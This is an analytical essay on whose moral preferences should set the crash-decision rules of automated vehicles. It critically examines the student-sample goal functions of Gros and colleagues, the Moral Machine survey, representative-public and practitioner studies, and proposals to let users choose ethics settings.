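# Whose Moral Preferences Should Guide Automated Decisions When People Disagree, and What Student Samples Can Tell Us

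## How people's answers become a machine's rule

An automated vehicle can drive itself for some or all of a journey. The usual classification has five levels, and from level 3 upwards the system can drive, at least for stretches, without anybody watching the road. Most of what such a vehicle does raises no moral question, but occasionally every available manoeuvre will injure somebody, spare one person at another's expense, or break a traffic law to avoid a collision. An automated ethical decision is a choice of this kind, in which a machine trades off harms, benefits or claims between people.

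Human drivers in that position react and are judged afterwards, but a machine's designers have to make the judgment in advance. They decide, openly or by default, how much a death counts against an injury, whether it matters who caused the danger, and whether age may play any part. People disagree about all of this. One response is to ask them for their moral preferences, meaning their stated choices about which outcome or action is right (as distinct from which would suit them), and to compute a rule from the answers. Asking for these preferences is called elicitation, and it can take the form of a survey, a choice task or anything else that gets people to reveal what they think. The answers still conflict and the vehicle needs one rule, so the rule will depend on whose answers went into it. Often those answers have come from university students.

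In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) carried out this procedure from questionnaire to formula, with participants from a Dutch campus. They present the small study as a proof of concept, but it merits a close look because every step from answers to rule required someone to make a decision, and most of those decisions are hard to see in the finished formula.

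### Goal functions and experiencers

The formula in question is a goal function. It scores each action open to the machine by weighted moral attributes, so that the machine can take the action with the highest score. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, had already argued for writing such a function down separately from the software that does the driving. A neural network that learns from driving footage picks up priorities that nobody can read off or easily amend. With a separate function, developers can answer for how well the vehicle drives, and regulators can check what it aims at. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give the simplest version, a weighted sum:

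U(x) = w₁u₁(A₁(x)) + w₂u₂(A₂(x)) + …

Here x is a state of the world that the vehicle could bring about. A₁(x) is the level of the first attribute in that state (a severe injury, for instance), u₁ turns that level into a number, and w₁ sets how much the attribute counts. The vehicle simulates the outcome of each manoeuvre, adds up the terms and chooses the manoeuvre with the largest total. Adding the terms is convenient, but it is also a moral assumption, because it implies that running a red light subtracts the same number of points whether the person in danger is a child or an adult, careless or blameless.

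The formula does not fix the weights, so the group relies on augmented utilitarianism to set them. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, proposed this framework as a basis for goal functions that would avoid "perverse instantiation", where a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. The name is slightly misleading because utilitarianism is a theory of what people ought to do, whereas Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral Programming*, call their framework descriptive and non-normative, meaning that it records how people judge. Virtue ethics concentrates on the agent, duty-based ethics on the action and consequentialism on the outcome. Augmented utilitarianism considers all three and adds the experiencer, the person who observes and evaluates the situation.

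The framework has no moral verdicts of its own and takes them from the experiencers, so the choice of experiencers determines much of the rule's moral content. In the *Methodology* paper, a moral authority, typically a governance body or a legislature, appoints individuals as experiencers to represent society's values. In the 2024 paper, the experiencers are a large, diverse and representative sample of the population, and regulators check the results against the law. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) describes them as impartial observers who say what the vehicle should do rather than what they would do in the driver's seat. The paper likens this stance to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society.

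These descriptions do not refer to the same people. Impartiality is a way of answering that anyone can attempt. Twenty students who set their own interests aside still answer according to the values they already hold.

### A hundred ratings

In the *Methodology* study, Gros and colleagues gave the role of experiencer to 100 people they recruited on campus through posters, word of mouth and direct approaches, and paid them 10 euros each. No authority appointed anyone. Seventy-three participants were aged 18 to 24, and the other 27 were 25 to 34. This is a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers chose people who were easy to reach.

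The participants read pairs of traffic scenarios, each with a critical version (life or death) and a non-critical one (ordinary driving). In one critical scenario, the brakes of an empty vehicle fail in front of a crosswalk where a supermarket cashier and a lawyer are walking. After each scenario, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each attribute on a list was to the vehicle's decision. In critical scenarios, physical harm had the highest mean rating, at 4.61. Psychological harm followed at 3.69, then perceived vulnerability, such as a disability (3.55), the moral responsibility of the person at risk (3.11) and "fair innings" (3.08), the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, so the young have more to lose. Social utility, a person's supposed value to society, was rated lowest at 1.86. The legality of the vehicle's action averaged 2.42 in critical scenarios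 and 3.07 in non-critical ones.

Participants could also add to the list, and their comments led to the inclusion of environmental harm and energy efficiency. They split almost evenly, 51 to 49, on whether the original list was complete.

The authors declined to strike any attribute off the list, partly because that decision belongs to the legislator and partly because students and university staff were a "potentially biased sample". Social status counted for less in their results than in the Moral Machine, a very large online survey of crash dilemmas. One explanation they offered was that students tend to be more progressive. That may well be right, but it is an awkward thing to say about people who are standing in for society.

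### The choice experiment

Researchers use a discrete choice experiment to estimate how much weight people give each factor. Participants choose between described options, and a statistical model estimates the weights from their choices. Ratings cannot supply these weights, because a participant who gives both physical harm and legality a 5 has not shown how much lawbreaking she would accept to prevent an injury.

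For this later experiment, Gros and colleagues used six attributes. They kept five from the earlier studies (physical harm, psychological damage, moral responsibility, fair innings and legality), saying that participants had consistently ranked these highest, and added environmental harm. The six do not include perceived vulnerability, although it had come third in the critical scenarios of the *Methodology* study. Each attribute had four levels. Moral responsibility, for example, ranged from someone who runs onto the road without looking to someone pushed there by another person.

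Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 descriptions of an outcome, far too many to ask anyone about. Design software reduced these to 30 scenarios, 12 critical and 18 non-critical, chosen to yield as much statistical information as possible. Each participant answered 24. Each scenario described two vehicle actions side by side in words, giving the level of every attribute, and participants could choose either action or neither.

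The researchers also kept mild and severe physical harm in separate scenarios. Participants compared either two outcomes with at most a minor injury or two outcomes with a severe injury or a death. The researchers reasoned that if a scenario mixed the two, everybody would avoid the severe harm and the other attributes would hardly affect the choice. In the critical scenarios, they used only the two highest levels of psychological damage, because people in a pilot study had thought a fatal accident without distress made no sense.

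The researchers recruited 89 people through posters and announcements on campus, then excluded two who failed attention checks. Students made up 78% of the sample. Four in five participants were between 18 and 24, and only 2% were over 34. Only 8% travelled mainly by car. The researchers deliberately sought a group that was relatively homogeneous in age, education and digital literacy. They also wanted the participants to act as "moral representatives of society", and the paper's title refers to societal preferences. It is not obvious that such a homogeneous sample can also represent society.

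### From choices to weights

To get from choices to weights the authors used a multinomial logit model. The model assigns each option a score, the sum of the weights of its levels, and assumes that people choose the option with the higher score more often the larger the gap. For two options the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. Estimating the weights means finding the values that make people's actual choices most probable.

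This model gives everyone the same weights. If one participant cares a great deal about the law and another not at all, the model treats the difference as noise around those shared weights. A more elaborate version, the mixed logit, lets weights vary from person to person. The paper acknowledges this option but doesn't use it because it needs more data.

The rule has two stages and uses two sets of weights, one estimated from 837 choices in critical scenarios and the other from 1,251 choices in non-critical ones. In the first stage, the machine sorts each action by physical harm alone into a lower group (no harm or minor injury) or a higher group (severe injury or death). If the actions fall in different groups, it chooses the one in the lower group. If they fall in the same group, it goes on to the second stage and adds up the weights for that group.

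The first stage is the most consequential part of the rule, but none of the 87 participants' choices tested it, because no scenario mixed the groups. It rests on a pilot study of ten participants, in which physical harm dominated. The follow-up questions provide some support, since every participant said that a vehicle should always take physical harm into account. That is a good reason to give severe harm a lot of weight, but the experiment did not test the stronger claim that it should outweigh every combination of other considerations.

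The weights for critical scenarios, which Gros and colleagues published in full, are these. A lower number makes an option less attractive.

| Attribute | Level and weight | Level and weight | Level and weight | Level and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | not used | not used | severe injury 0.45 | death −0.70 |
| Psychological damage | not used | not used | moderate distress −0.99 | severe trauma −1.54 |
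| Moral responsibility of the person harmed | full 0 | partial −1.40 | none −1.89 | victim of external factors −1.47 |
| Fair innings (age) | over 80: 0 | 50–70: −0.33 | 20–49: −1.77 | child −1.30 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | legal 0 | minor infraction −1.71 | moderate infraction −1.24 | severe violation −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | minimal 0 | low 0.49 | moderate −0.41 | high −0.60 |

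In a choice between two options, only differences between levels matter. The positive number for a severe injury means that an injury is 1.15 points better than a death, not that anyone liked injuries. Harming a blameless person instead of a fully responsible one lowers an option's score by 1.89 points, a severe traffic violation lowers it by 1.87, and harming somebody aged 20 to 49 instead of somebody over 80 lowers it by 1.77. Each of these differences is larger than the one between severe injury and death. The authors conclude that physical harm and psychological damage were the most influential attributes. That matches what participants told them, but it is hard to derive from these numbers.

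Some details of the table are not very reliable. Harm to a child carries a smaller penalty than harm to an adult under 50, and a minor infraction carries a larger one than a moderate infraction. The two age weights have standard errors of about 0.65, so their order could easily be due to chance.

In non-critical scenarios, the largest single weight was the one for severe trauma (−1.99), and age mattered much less. Gros and colleagues compare the two sets of weights directly, but logit models fitted separately need not share a scale. For example, they infer that blame matters more when lives are at stake because the weight for a person with no responsibility is −1.89 in critical scenarios and −0.72 in the others. They may be right, but all the non-critical weights would also be closer to zero if participants answered the low-stakes questions more erratically.

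### How good is the fit?

The researchers simplified the model before testing its predictions. Many of the estimated weights were so strongly correlated that the data could not separate them (13 pairs in the critical model, 30 in the non-critical one), so they dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 parameters. They then split the choices into five parts and predicted each part in turn with a model fitted on the other four. The model predicted 63.8% of the choices between A and B correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts.

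The weights therefore capture a real pattern in people's answers, but they miss the actual answer more than a third of the time. The paper also reports a second measure of fit, McFadden's rho-squared, of 0.43 for critical scenarios and 0.46 for non-critical ones, and describes these values as strong. Both values compare the model with a guess that gives all three options, including "neither", an equal chance. But participants chose "neither" only 3.4% of the time, and a guess that used this fact and split the rest evenly between A and B would already score about 0.26. More than half of the apparent fit comes from predicting that people seldom opt out.

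The 63.8% measures how well the model predicted further choices by people some of whose answers had already been used to build it. The five parts contained 417 or 418 choices each. Every participant made 24 choices, and neither number is a multiple of 24, so the split must have run through individual participants. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the model generalises to people outside the study, whether they are from the same campus or have less in common with the participants, as a retired lorry driver might.

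The participants did not agree much with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.29. That is well below the 0.67 that researchers conventionally want for even tentative conclusions.

### What people said and what they chose

After the choice tasks, Gros and colleagues asked participants which attributes a vehicle should always consider and which it should never consider. Only 10% said it should always consider fair innings, the attribute based on age, and 12% said it never should. Participants often described using age as ethically problematic, and some legal rules forbid it. Yet in the critical scenarios, age influenced their choices about as much as any other attribute. Legality also has some of the largest weights in the table, although more participants wanted it never to count (21%)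 than always to count (13%).

The contrast is less stark than it first looks. Someone who does not say that age must always count may still think it relevant sometimes, and most participants fell between the two extremes. But whoever builds the rule still has to decide whether to rely on people's choices or their direct statements. The authors favour choices, because people often struggle to put their preferences into words. One could instead favour statements, because a person who leans towards the young under pressure, but on reflection thinks that age should not matter, may regard the leaning as a bias that a machine ought not to copy. A discrete choice experiment counts the leaning but not the view reached on reflection.

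Some of the participants' comments also fit badly with a weighted sum. Several said that moral responsibility mattered less to them when the person at risk was a child, but an additive function applies the same penalty for harming a blameless person at every age. Others admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. The way a scenario is presented also affects people's answers. In the *Moral Attribute Elicitation* study, Gros and colleagues found that 3D animations led participants to give more priority to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car, than flat schematic drawings did. Participants in the choice experiment instead read lists of levels.

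### One case, worked through

Suppose a vehicle has two manoeuvres left, both of them legal and with minimal damage to the environment. Option A severely injures a blameless adult of between 20 and 49 and causes moderate distress. Option B kills a person of over 80 who ran onto the road without looking, and causes severe trauma. Both outcomes belong to the high-harm group, so the first stage of the rule does not separate them, and the weights decide. Leaving out the constants that the model adds for each option's position on the screen, the scores are:

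A: 0.45 − 0.99 − 1.89 − 1.77 = −4.20

B: −0.70 − 1.54 + 0 + 0 = −2.24

Physical and psychological harm together count 1.70 points towards option A, while blame and age count 3.66 points towards option B. That leaves B ahead by 1.96 points, which the logit formula turns into a probability of about 88% that a participant would choose B. The machine would therefore choose B and let the old person die. Without age, it would still choose B, but by only 0.19 points, and the predicted probability would be close to 50%.

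This is an illustration, not a finding about what Dutch students think of this case. The weight for the younger adult is very imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval from about −3.0 to −0.5. At the end closer to zero, the probability of B falls to 67%. The simplified model also drops or merges some levels, including the two that describe the person in option B, "fully responsible" and "fully lived life". The published weights come from the earlier, fuller model, and the 63.8% comes from the simplified one.

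A probability of 88% means that the model predicts roughly one choice in eight will go the other way. But whatever the exact numbers are, the goal function picks the option with the higher score, so in this example it would choose B every time.

### What the authors claim for it

Gros and colleagues write that their function represents the central tendency of preferences in a sample of university students, which is enough to show that such a function can be derived from data. They do not claim to have found the moral views of society. In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), Gros likewise treats the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility within a longer project.

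The proposed next step is a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, which consists of four connected loops covering governance, design, development and operation. Participants would watch simulations of the vehicle's decisions, with the reasons for each, and say whether they found the decisions acceptable. If they kept objecting to how the vehicle treats responsibility, for example, the designers would change the weights or the shape of the function. Regulators would keep the rules within the law, and other countries would run their own experiments to obtain their own weights.

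A loop of this kind could repair many of the faults above. It could expose a missing attribute, or a case like the old person's death that looks wrong once people see it. But it cannot correct for leaving people out. Feedback from a second group of students, for example, would bring the function closer to what students think.

Gros and colleagues raise a related concern. Researchers often assume that a student sample is homogeneous because its members have similar backgrounds, but the paper points out that nobody has established whether such groups are homogeneous in their moral values. It adds that a more mixed sample would not necessarily agree less. Gros and colleagues leave it to the field to decide whose preferences should guide the machine when there is no consensus.

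Whose preferences should count is a moral and political question. A choice experiment cannot answer it, because someone must decide whom to invite before the experiment begins. If the answer is the general public, it is partly a factual question whether students can represent other people, and on which points they cannot. Whether people of similar age and education agree with one another is also a factual question. If they do not, a student sample will not give a clear answer even for students on that campus.

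## The view that a representative public should decide

On this view, a machine's moral rules should follow the preferences of a representative sample of the public, because the whole population will have to live with the machine. A representative sample is a group selected so that its members' answers estimate those of a named population, such as the adults of a country. Using such a sample would address the objection that people on one campus shouldn't set a rule for roads everybody uses.

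The best-known arguments for letting a representative public decide come from Edmond Awad, Jean-François Bonnefon, Iyad Rahwan and Azim Shariff. With several colleagues, they built the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas. However, they do not think the survey result should simply become the rule.

### Why ask the public?

Supporters of this view worry first about public acceptance. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that even if ethicists agreed on how a vehicle should choose between victims, their work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree with their solution" and refused to switch to the new vehicles. Automated vehicles could prevent a great many road deaths, so more people would die if the public refused them. An ideal rule that deters people from using the safer cars may therefore do more harm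 than a slightly worse rule that they accept.

Another question is who has the authority to choose. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) imagine that conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for automated cars would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would save 80 lives. An engineer can build either program, but her job doesn't give her a mandate to decide that cyclists should bear nearly all of the remaining risk.

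Ethicists have thought about such questions for longer, but they disagree with one another. Awad and colleagues suggest that policy experts may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when they cannot reach a consensus. One could argue further that if expert argument leaves a question open, one expert's casting vote should not outweigh the preferences of the people who have to live with the result.

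These arguments do not all support asking the same people. If the worry is that the public will reject the technology, it matters most to ask those whose rejection would hurt it, such as likely buyers and protesters. There is little reason to ask a pensioner who will never own a car or write to a newspaper. But the car could still hit her, so her views count as much as anyone's if the worry is that engineers lack a mandate. Only the argument from mandate clearly calls for a representative sample.

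### Society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) sets out the political theory behind the project. It starts from the "human in the loop", a familiar engineering arrangement in which a person supervises an automated system. The supervisor can spot and correct errors, and someone is accountable if things go wrong. This works well when everyone affected wants the same thing. For example, a pilot can supervise an autopilot without consulting the passengers because they all want to land safely.

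An algorithm that controls millions of cars has no such agreed goal. Rahwan proposes putting society in the loop, which he sums up as human in the loop plus a social contract. Social contract theorists since Thomas Hobbes have held that a government's authority rests on the consent of the people it governs. Rahwan argues that some algorithms now govern important parts of people's lives and need a comparable basis. Society would have to agree on how to trade values such as security and privacy against each other, and on how to divide the benefits and burdens. If driverless cars make roads safer, for example, somebody has to decide how passengers and pedestrians will share the improvement.

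Rahwan compares the arrangement with ordinary government. Citizens vote, answer opinion polls and form associations, officials handle the details, and citizens judge the outcome and can replace the people in charge. Speed limits are one trade-off managed this way. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but also all driving, so regulators look for a balance that society can live with and adjust it as they learn. The trade-offs inside a vehicle's software are harder to see than a speed limit, and they may change after release if the system keeps learning. Rahwan therefore wants some tools that let the public state its expectations in a form engineers can program, and others that let it check whether the machine complies.

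In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues divide the work among four groups. Engineers explain what the machines can do, scholars in the humanities propose how they ought to behave, behavioural scientists measure what the public expects, and regulators monitor performance and change companies' incentives. A survey like the Moral Machine measures public expectations. In Rahwan's comparison, it corresponds to an opinion poll rather than an election. People who answer dilemmas on a website have not consented to whatever rule someone later computes from their answers, and they cannot vote anyone out if they dislike it.

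### The Moral Machine

The site went online in June 2016, and the main analysis covers answers up to December 2017. Visitors saw a vehicle that could not avoid killing somebody and clicked on whichever of two outcomes they preferred. The researchers left out the option to brake in time so that nobody could escape the dilemma.

The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the elderly, women or men, fit or less fit people, people of higher or lower social status, pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six factors and one that was entirely random. The software randomised the other three factors throughout. Each outcome killed a group of one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal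 and a cat. This allows roughly 26 million dilemmas, so the researchers wanted a large number of participants, and they got 2.3 million from 233 countries and territories.

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by taking the probability that participants spared characters with one attribute and subtracting the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over the scenario's other features. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Participants had to spare exactly one of two groups in each dilemma, so this difference means they spared the younger group about three times in four.

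The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among individual characters, participants most favoured the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. They also favoured people who crossed legally and, less strongly, women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

#### Who took part

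The Moral Machine's participants selected themselves, and most had heard of the site through press coverage or from people sharing it. About 586,000 of them supplied some information about themselves. Most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, while 27% were women and 2% gave their gender as "other". The site reached far more countries than a poster on a Dutch campus could, but its typical participant was similar to the people on that campus.

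Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered in the United States, where they could compare their participants with those in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. Their sample had too many men and too many young people. They reweighted it so that its mix of gender, age, income and education matched the official figures, a correction known as post-stratification. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the second weakest of the nine.

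That exception is awkward for the tie-breaker argument. Germany was the first country to draft ethical guidelines for automated vehicles. According to *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, written by one of the Moral Machine's creators for Behavioral Scientist, the German experts could not settle how to weigh the driver's life against the lives of uninvolved people. The experts were tied, but the public's preference on the nearest question was weak and changed with the make-up of the sample.

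The researchers also asked whether people's characteristics affected their answers, using 492,921 participants who completed a survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. They found no sizeable effect, with every coefficient below 0.1. Among the largest effects, men were "0.06%" less inclined to spare female characters, and a one standard deviation increase in religiosity was associated with a "0.09%" greater inclination to spare humans. The percent signs may be a mistake, because on the probability scale used for the other results, 0.06 would be six percentage points. No characteristic divided participants into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

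This is somewhat reassuring for anyone working with a skewed sample. But the women and older people in the comparison chose to visit a website about driverless cars, and they may differ from those who did not. Neither reweighting nor a very large number of visitors can correct for that. Differences in strength can matter too, because a goal function compares weighted sums, and a slightly larger weight on one attribute can sometimes reverse the decision.

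Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what society prefers, but that the sample is arguably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" likely to adopt driverless cars early. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to predict whether the cars will sell. It leaves the argument from mandate with almost no support, however, because early adopters have no more right than engineers to decide how much risk other people should bear.

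### Which public?

Even a perfect sample must be drawn from some population, and the Moral Machine's results suggest that the choice of population matters. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers calculated the nine preferences and put them on a common scale. They then grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories once under French leadership. The same clusters appeared when the analysis was limited to people who had looked only at the pictures, so differences between translations do not explain them.

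The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and a particularly strong preference for sparing women and fit people. These are differences of degree, since people in most countries leaned the same way on most questions. Eastern countries, for example, still tended to spare the young.

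Some of the variation follows economic and political differences. In countries with greater economic inequality, participants distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, they were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues argue that a rule that makes law-abiding pedestrians safer at jaywalkers' expense might therefore be welcomed in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A consulting firm had ranked these five countries as the most prepared for automated vehicles.

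States make traffic law, which seems a good reason to let each national public decide, but cars cross borders. A car that crosses the Rhine from Strasbourg leaves a country in the Southern cluster and enters one in the Western cluster, and it would be odd if the value placed on a pedestrian's life changed at the border. The essay in Behavioral Scientist suggests a general code for all countries, with each country working out the difficult details. That is probably what would happen, though it would leave those details to publics that disagree.

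Asking the whole world avoids the border problem, but a worldwide sample can still be unrepresentative. The Moral Machine's worldwide figures pool all the answers from the site's visitors, and the number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every person in the world had an equal say, countries where few people have heard of the Moral Machine would have far more weight.

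### Public and practitioners

In practice, the people who build AI systems make most of the decisions about what those systems should value. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, tested whether this makes a difference by putting the same questions to three groups: 743 people selected to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and income; 755 paid online workers of the kind who label data for AI systems; and 175 people who worked in AI. After the researchers removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

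Participants picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most of the values less important when they considered specific systems, such as one that screens loan applications. The online workers' priorities largely matched those of the representative sample.

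The choice of group hardly mattered in some conflicts between values. All three groups put safety before both autonomy and transparency, and majorities put privacy before performance. But when fairness conflicted with performance, the representative sample was almost evenly split, while the practitioners leaned more towards fairness. This difference was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for demographics and politics.

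So the choice of population changes the answer to some questions. But the practitioners were themselves a convenience sample. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 through Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at a large technology company. Some of the gap also reflects who works in AI rather than how the work changes them. Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap over fairness. A company could therefore bring its staff's views somewhat closer to the public's by hiring more conservatives.

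### One public, several answers

After choosing a population, a researcher still has to decide what to ask it and from what point of view. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) studied how a vehicle's software interprets camera images. The software might estimate a 51% chance that something is road and a 49% chance that it is a person. By default it picks the more likely label, which here could be fatal. The alternative is to specify how bad each kind of mistake would be and have the software choose the label with the lowest expected harm.

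The researchers randomly assigned 520 people online to the role of a passenger or of someone outside the car, then asked them to rate how serious these mistakes are. On average, those outside rated mistaking a human for drivable road as about six times as serious as the passengers did. Women rated it as about 11 times as serious as men did, so the Moral Machine's finding that gender hardly matters does not hold for every question.

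But the effect on the machine was much smaller. When Chan and colleagues used the answers in an image-recognition network, it correctly labelled between 93.7% and 94.6% of the parts of images that showed humans, whichever group's answers it used, compared with 91.8% under the default rule. On this measure, using the public's answers at all made more difference than which group gave them. The researchers did find that the groups' answers affected the detection of pedestrians at safety-critical distances, where a small difference could matter a great deal.

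Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, kept the dilemma the same and changed whom people judged. They recruited 1,002 US adults in August 2025, with quotas to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Participants read about a runaway mine train that will kill the four miners on board unless it is diverted onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant saw one of four versions. In three, the decision fell to a repairman, to a repair robot, or to the same robot with the added information that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, participants judged the engineers and said whether they may, and should, program the robot to divert the train.

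| Who was judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered support for the sacrifice, though not every difference was statistically significant. On permissibility, the programmed robot differed significantly from the plain robot (p = 0.029) and the repairman (p = 0.027), while the results for the engineers were borderline (p = 0.053 and 0.050). On what should happen, support was clearly lower in both versions with engineers than for the plain robot, but neither version differed significantly from the repairman. The wording of the question also mattered, since 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

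Chen and Xie suggest that people may tolerate a sacrifice in an emergency but object to making it a policy for all future cases, or that they may object to a machine making such a decision at all. The first explanation, if right, is a problem for the Moral Machine, whose participants judged what the self-driving car should do. A regulator has to decide what engineers may program cars to do, which is closer to the question on which Chen and Xie's participants were more reluctant.

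This difficulty is limited, because a majority favoured the sacrifice in all four versions, so a simple majority vote would have produced the same rule each time. The results would differ only if the rule depended on how strong the support was or required a larger majority, such as two-thirds. The study also used a single dilemma, set in a mine, and only Americans took part.

### When the public is prejudiced

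The Moral Machine's most uncomfortable findings concern social status. Participants preferred to save an executive over a homeless person, and a criminal came below a dog in the ranking of individual characters. If the public's preferences should decide, then presumably these should too, and a car would weigh pedestrians' social status when choosing whom to save.

The researchers reply that they never proposed this. The essay in Behavioral Scientist calls the preference for higher status "troubling" and says that the results are not meant to instruct programmers or regulators. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues agree that experts should regulate ethical trade-offs and that a referendum should not settle them. But they argue that experts need to know what the public thinks, so that they can either accommodate it or prepare for the friction. If policymakers decide that children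 should get no special protection, for example, they will have to explain the decision to a public that strongly disagrees and face the backlash when a car kills a child.

This position is sensible, but it gives up a good deal, because the public now only informs the people who decide. Some of the Moral Machine's creators also helped build a voting system from its data, but in these replies they do not claim that a vote should bind anyone.

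It also means that somebody must sort the acceptable preferences from the prejudices, and the survey cannot do that. Awad and colleagues describe the preference for the young as a possible building block for machine ethics, while the preference for executives is troubling. Most people would probably agree, but both preferences value some lives above others because of who the people are, and the German guidelines prohibit both for that reason. The preference for the young is stronger, but that cannot make it acceptable, since a strong preference for executives would be worse than a weak one. The argument from acceptance does not help either, because people can refuse to buy a car for bad reasons.

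A defender of the public's claim could answer that democracies face this problem all the time, and that they let majorities decide within limits set by basic rights. Rahwan's scheme allows such limits, since he wants society to identify both the fundamental rights that an AI system must respect and the trade-offs it may make. This seems to be the most defensible version of the view, but how much it leaves for the public to decide depends on where the limits lie. If the law follows the German guidelines and rules out distinctions based on personal features, the public can't decide whether age, gender, fitness or social status should count. Those are four of the Moral Machine's nine questions, and the guidelines also settle a fifth, whether to spare humans or pets.

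## The view that users should choose, and the view that everyone at risk should

A representative sample can help settle on one rule for every car, but perhaps one rule isn't needed. If people disagree about how a car should crash, each user could set her car to follow her own convictions. But people outside the car may die because of a setting they had no part in choosing. Both groups can claim standing, which means being someone whose preferences count.

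### The tunnel and the hospital bed

The philosopher Jason Millar argues that the user should choose, using a case he calls the tunnel problem in Carleton University's *Should your driverless car kill you to save the life of a child* (2015). You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips. The car can hit the child, or it can swerve into the wall and kill you.

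In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, Millar compares the tunnel problem with medicine. A doctor who imposes her own answer to an end-of-life question violates the patient's autonomy, which is considered wrongful paternalism in medical ethics. Millar thinks the tunnel problem is just as personal, so designers who fix the answer in advance practise "paternalism by design". According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he would let buyers choose an "ethics package" with the car. He doesn't think every option should be available, and calls it absurd to allow a program that swerves only to avoid males.

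The analogy supports only half of Millar's conclusion. If a passenger would rather die than kill a child, a designer who overrules her does treat her paternalistically. But if she would rather kill the child, overruling her is not paternalistic, because paternalism means overriding people for their own good, and here the rule protects the child. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes the point in terms of consent. A customer can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over by the customer's car. The worry is realistic, since Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

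### How an ethical knob works

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, make a similar proposal on legal grounds. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save her own life can often plead necessity, but it is doubtful whether the plea would protect a programmer who writes the same choice into a car months earlier, when he is in no danger himself. The paper therefore proposes returning the choice to someone whose life is at stake.

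The simplest version of their knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths. When the passengers are safe either way, for example when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

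Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The user picks a number x between 0 and 1 as the weight of a passenger's life, and a third party's life gets the remaining weight, 1 − x. The car then compares two expected harms:

swerving: x × (probability that swerving kills the passenger)

going straight: (1 − x) × (probability that going straight kills the third party)

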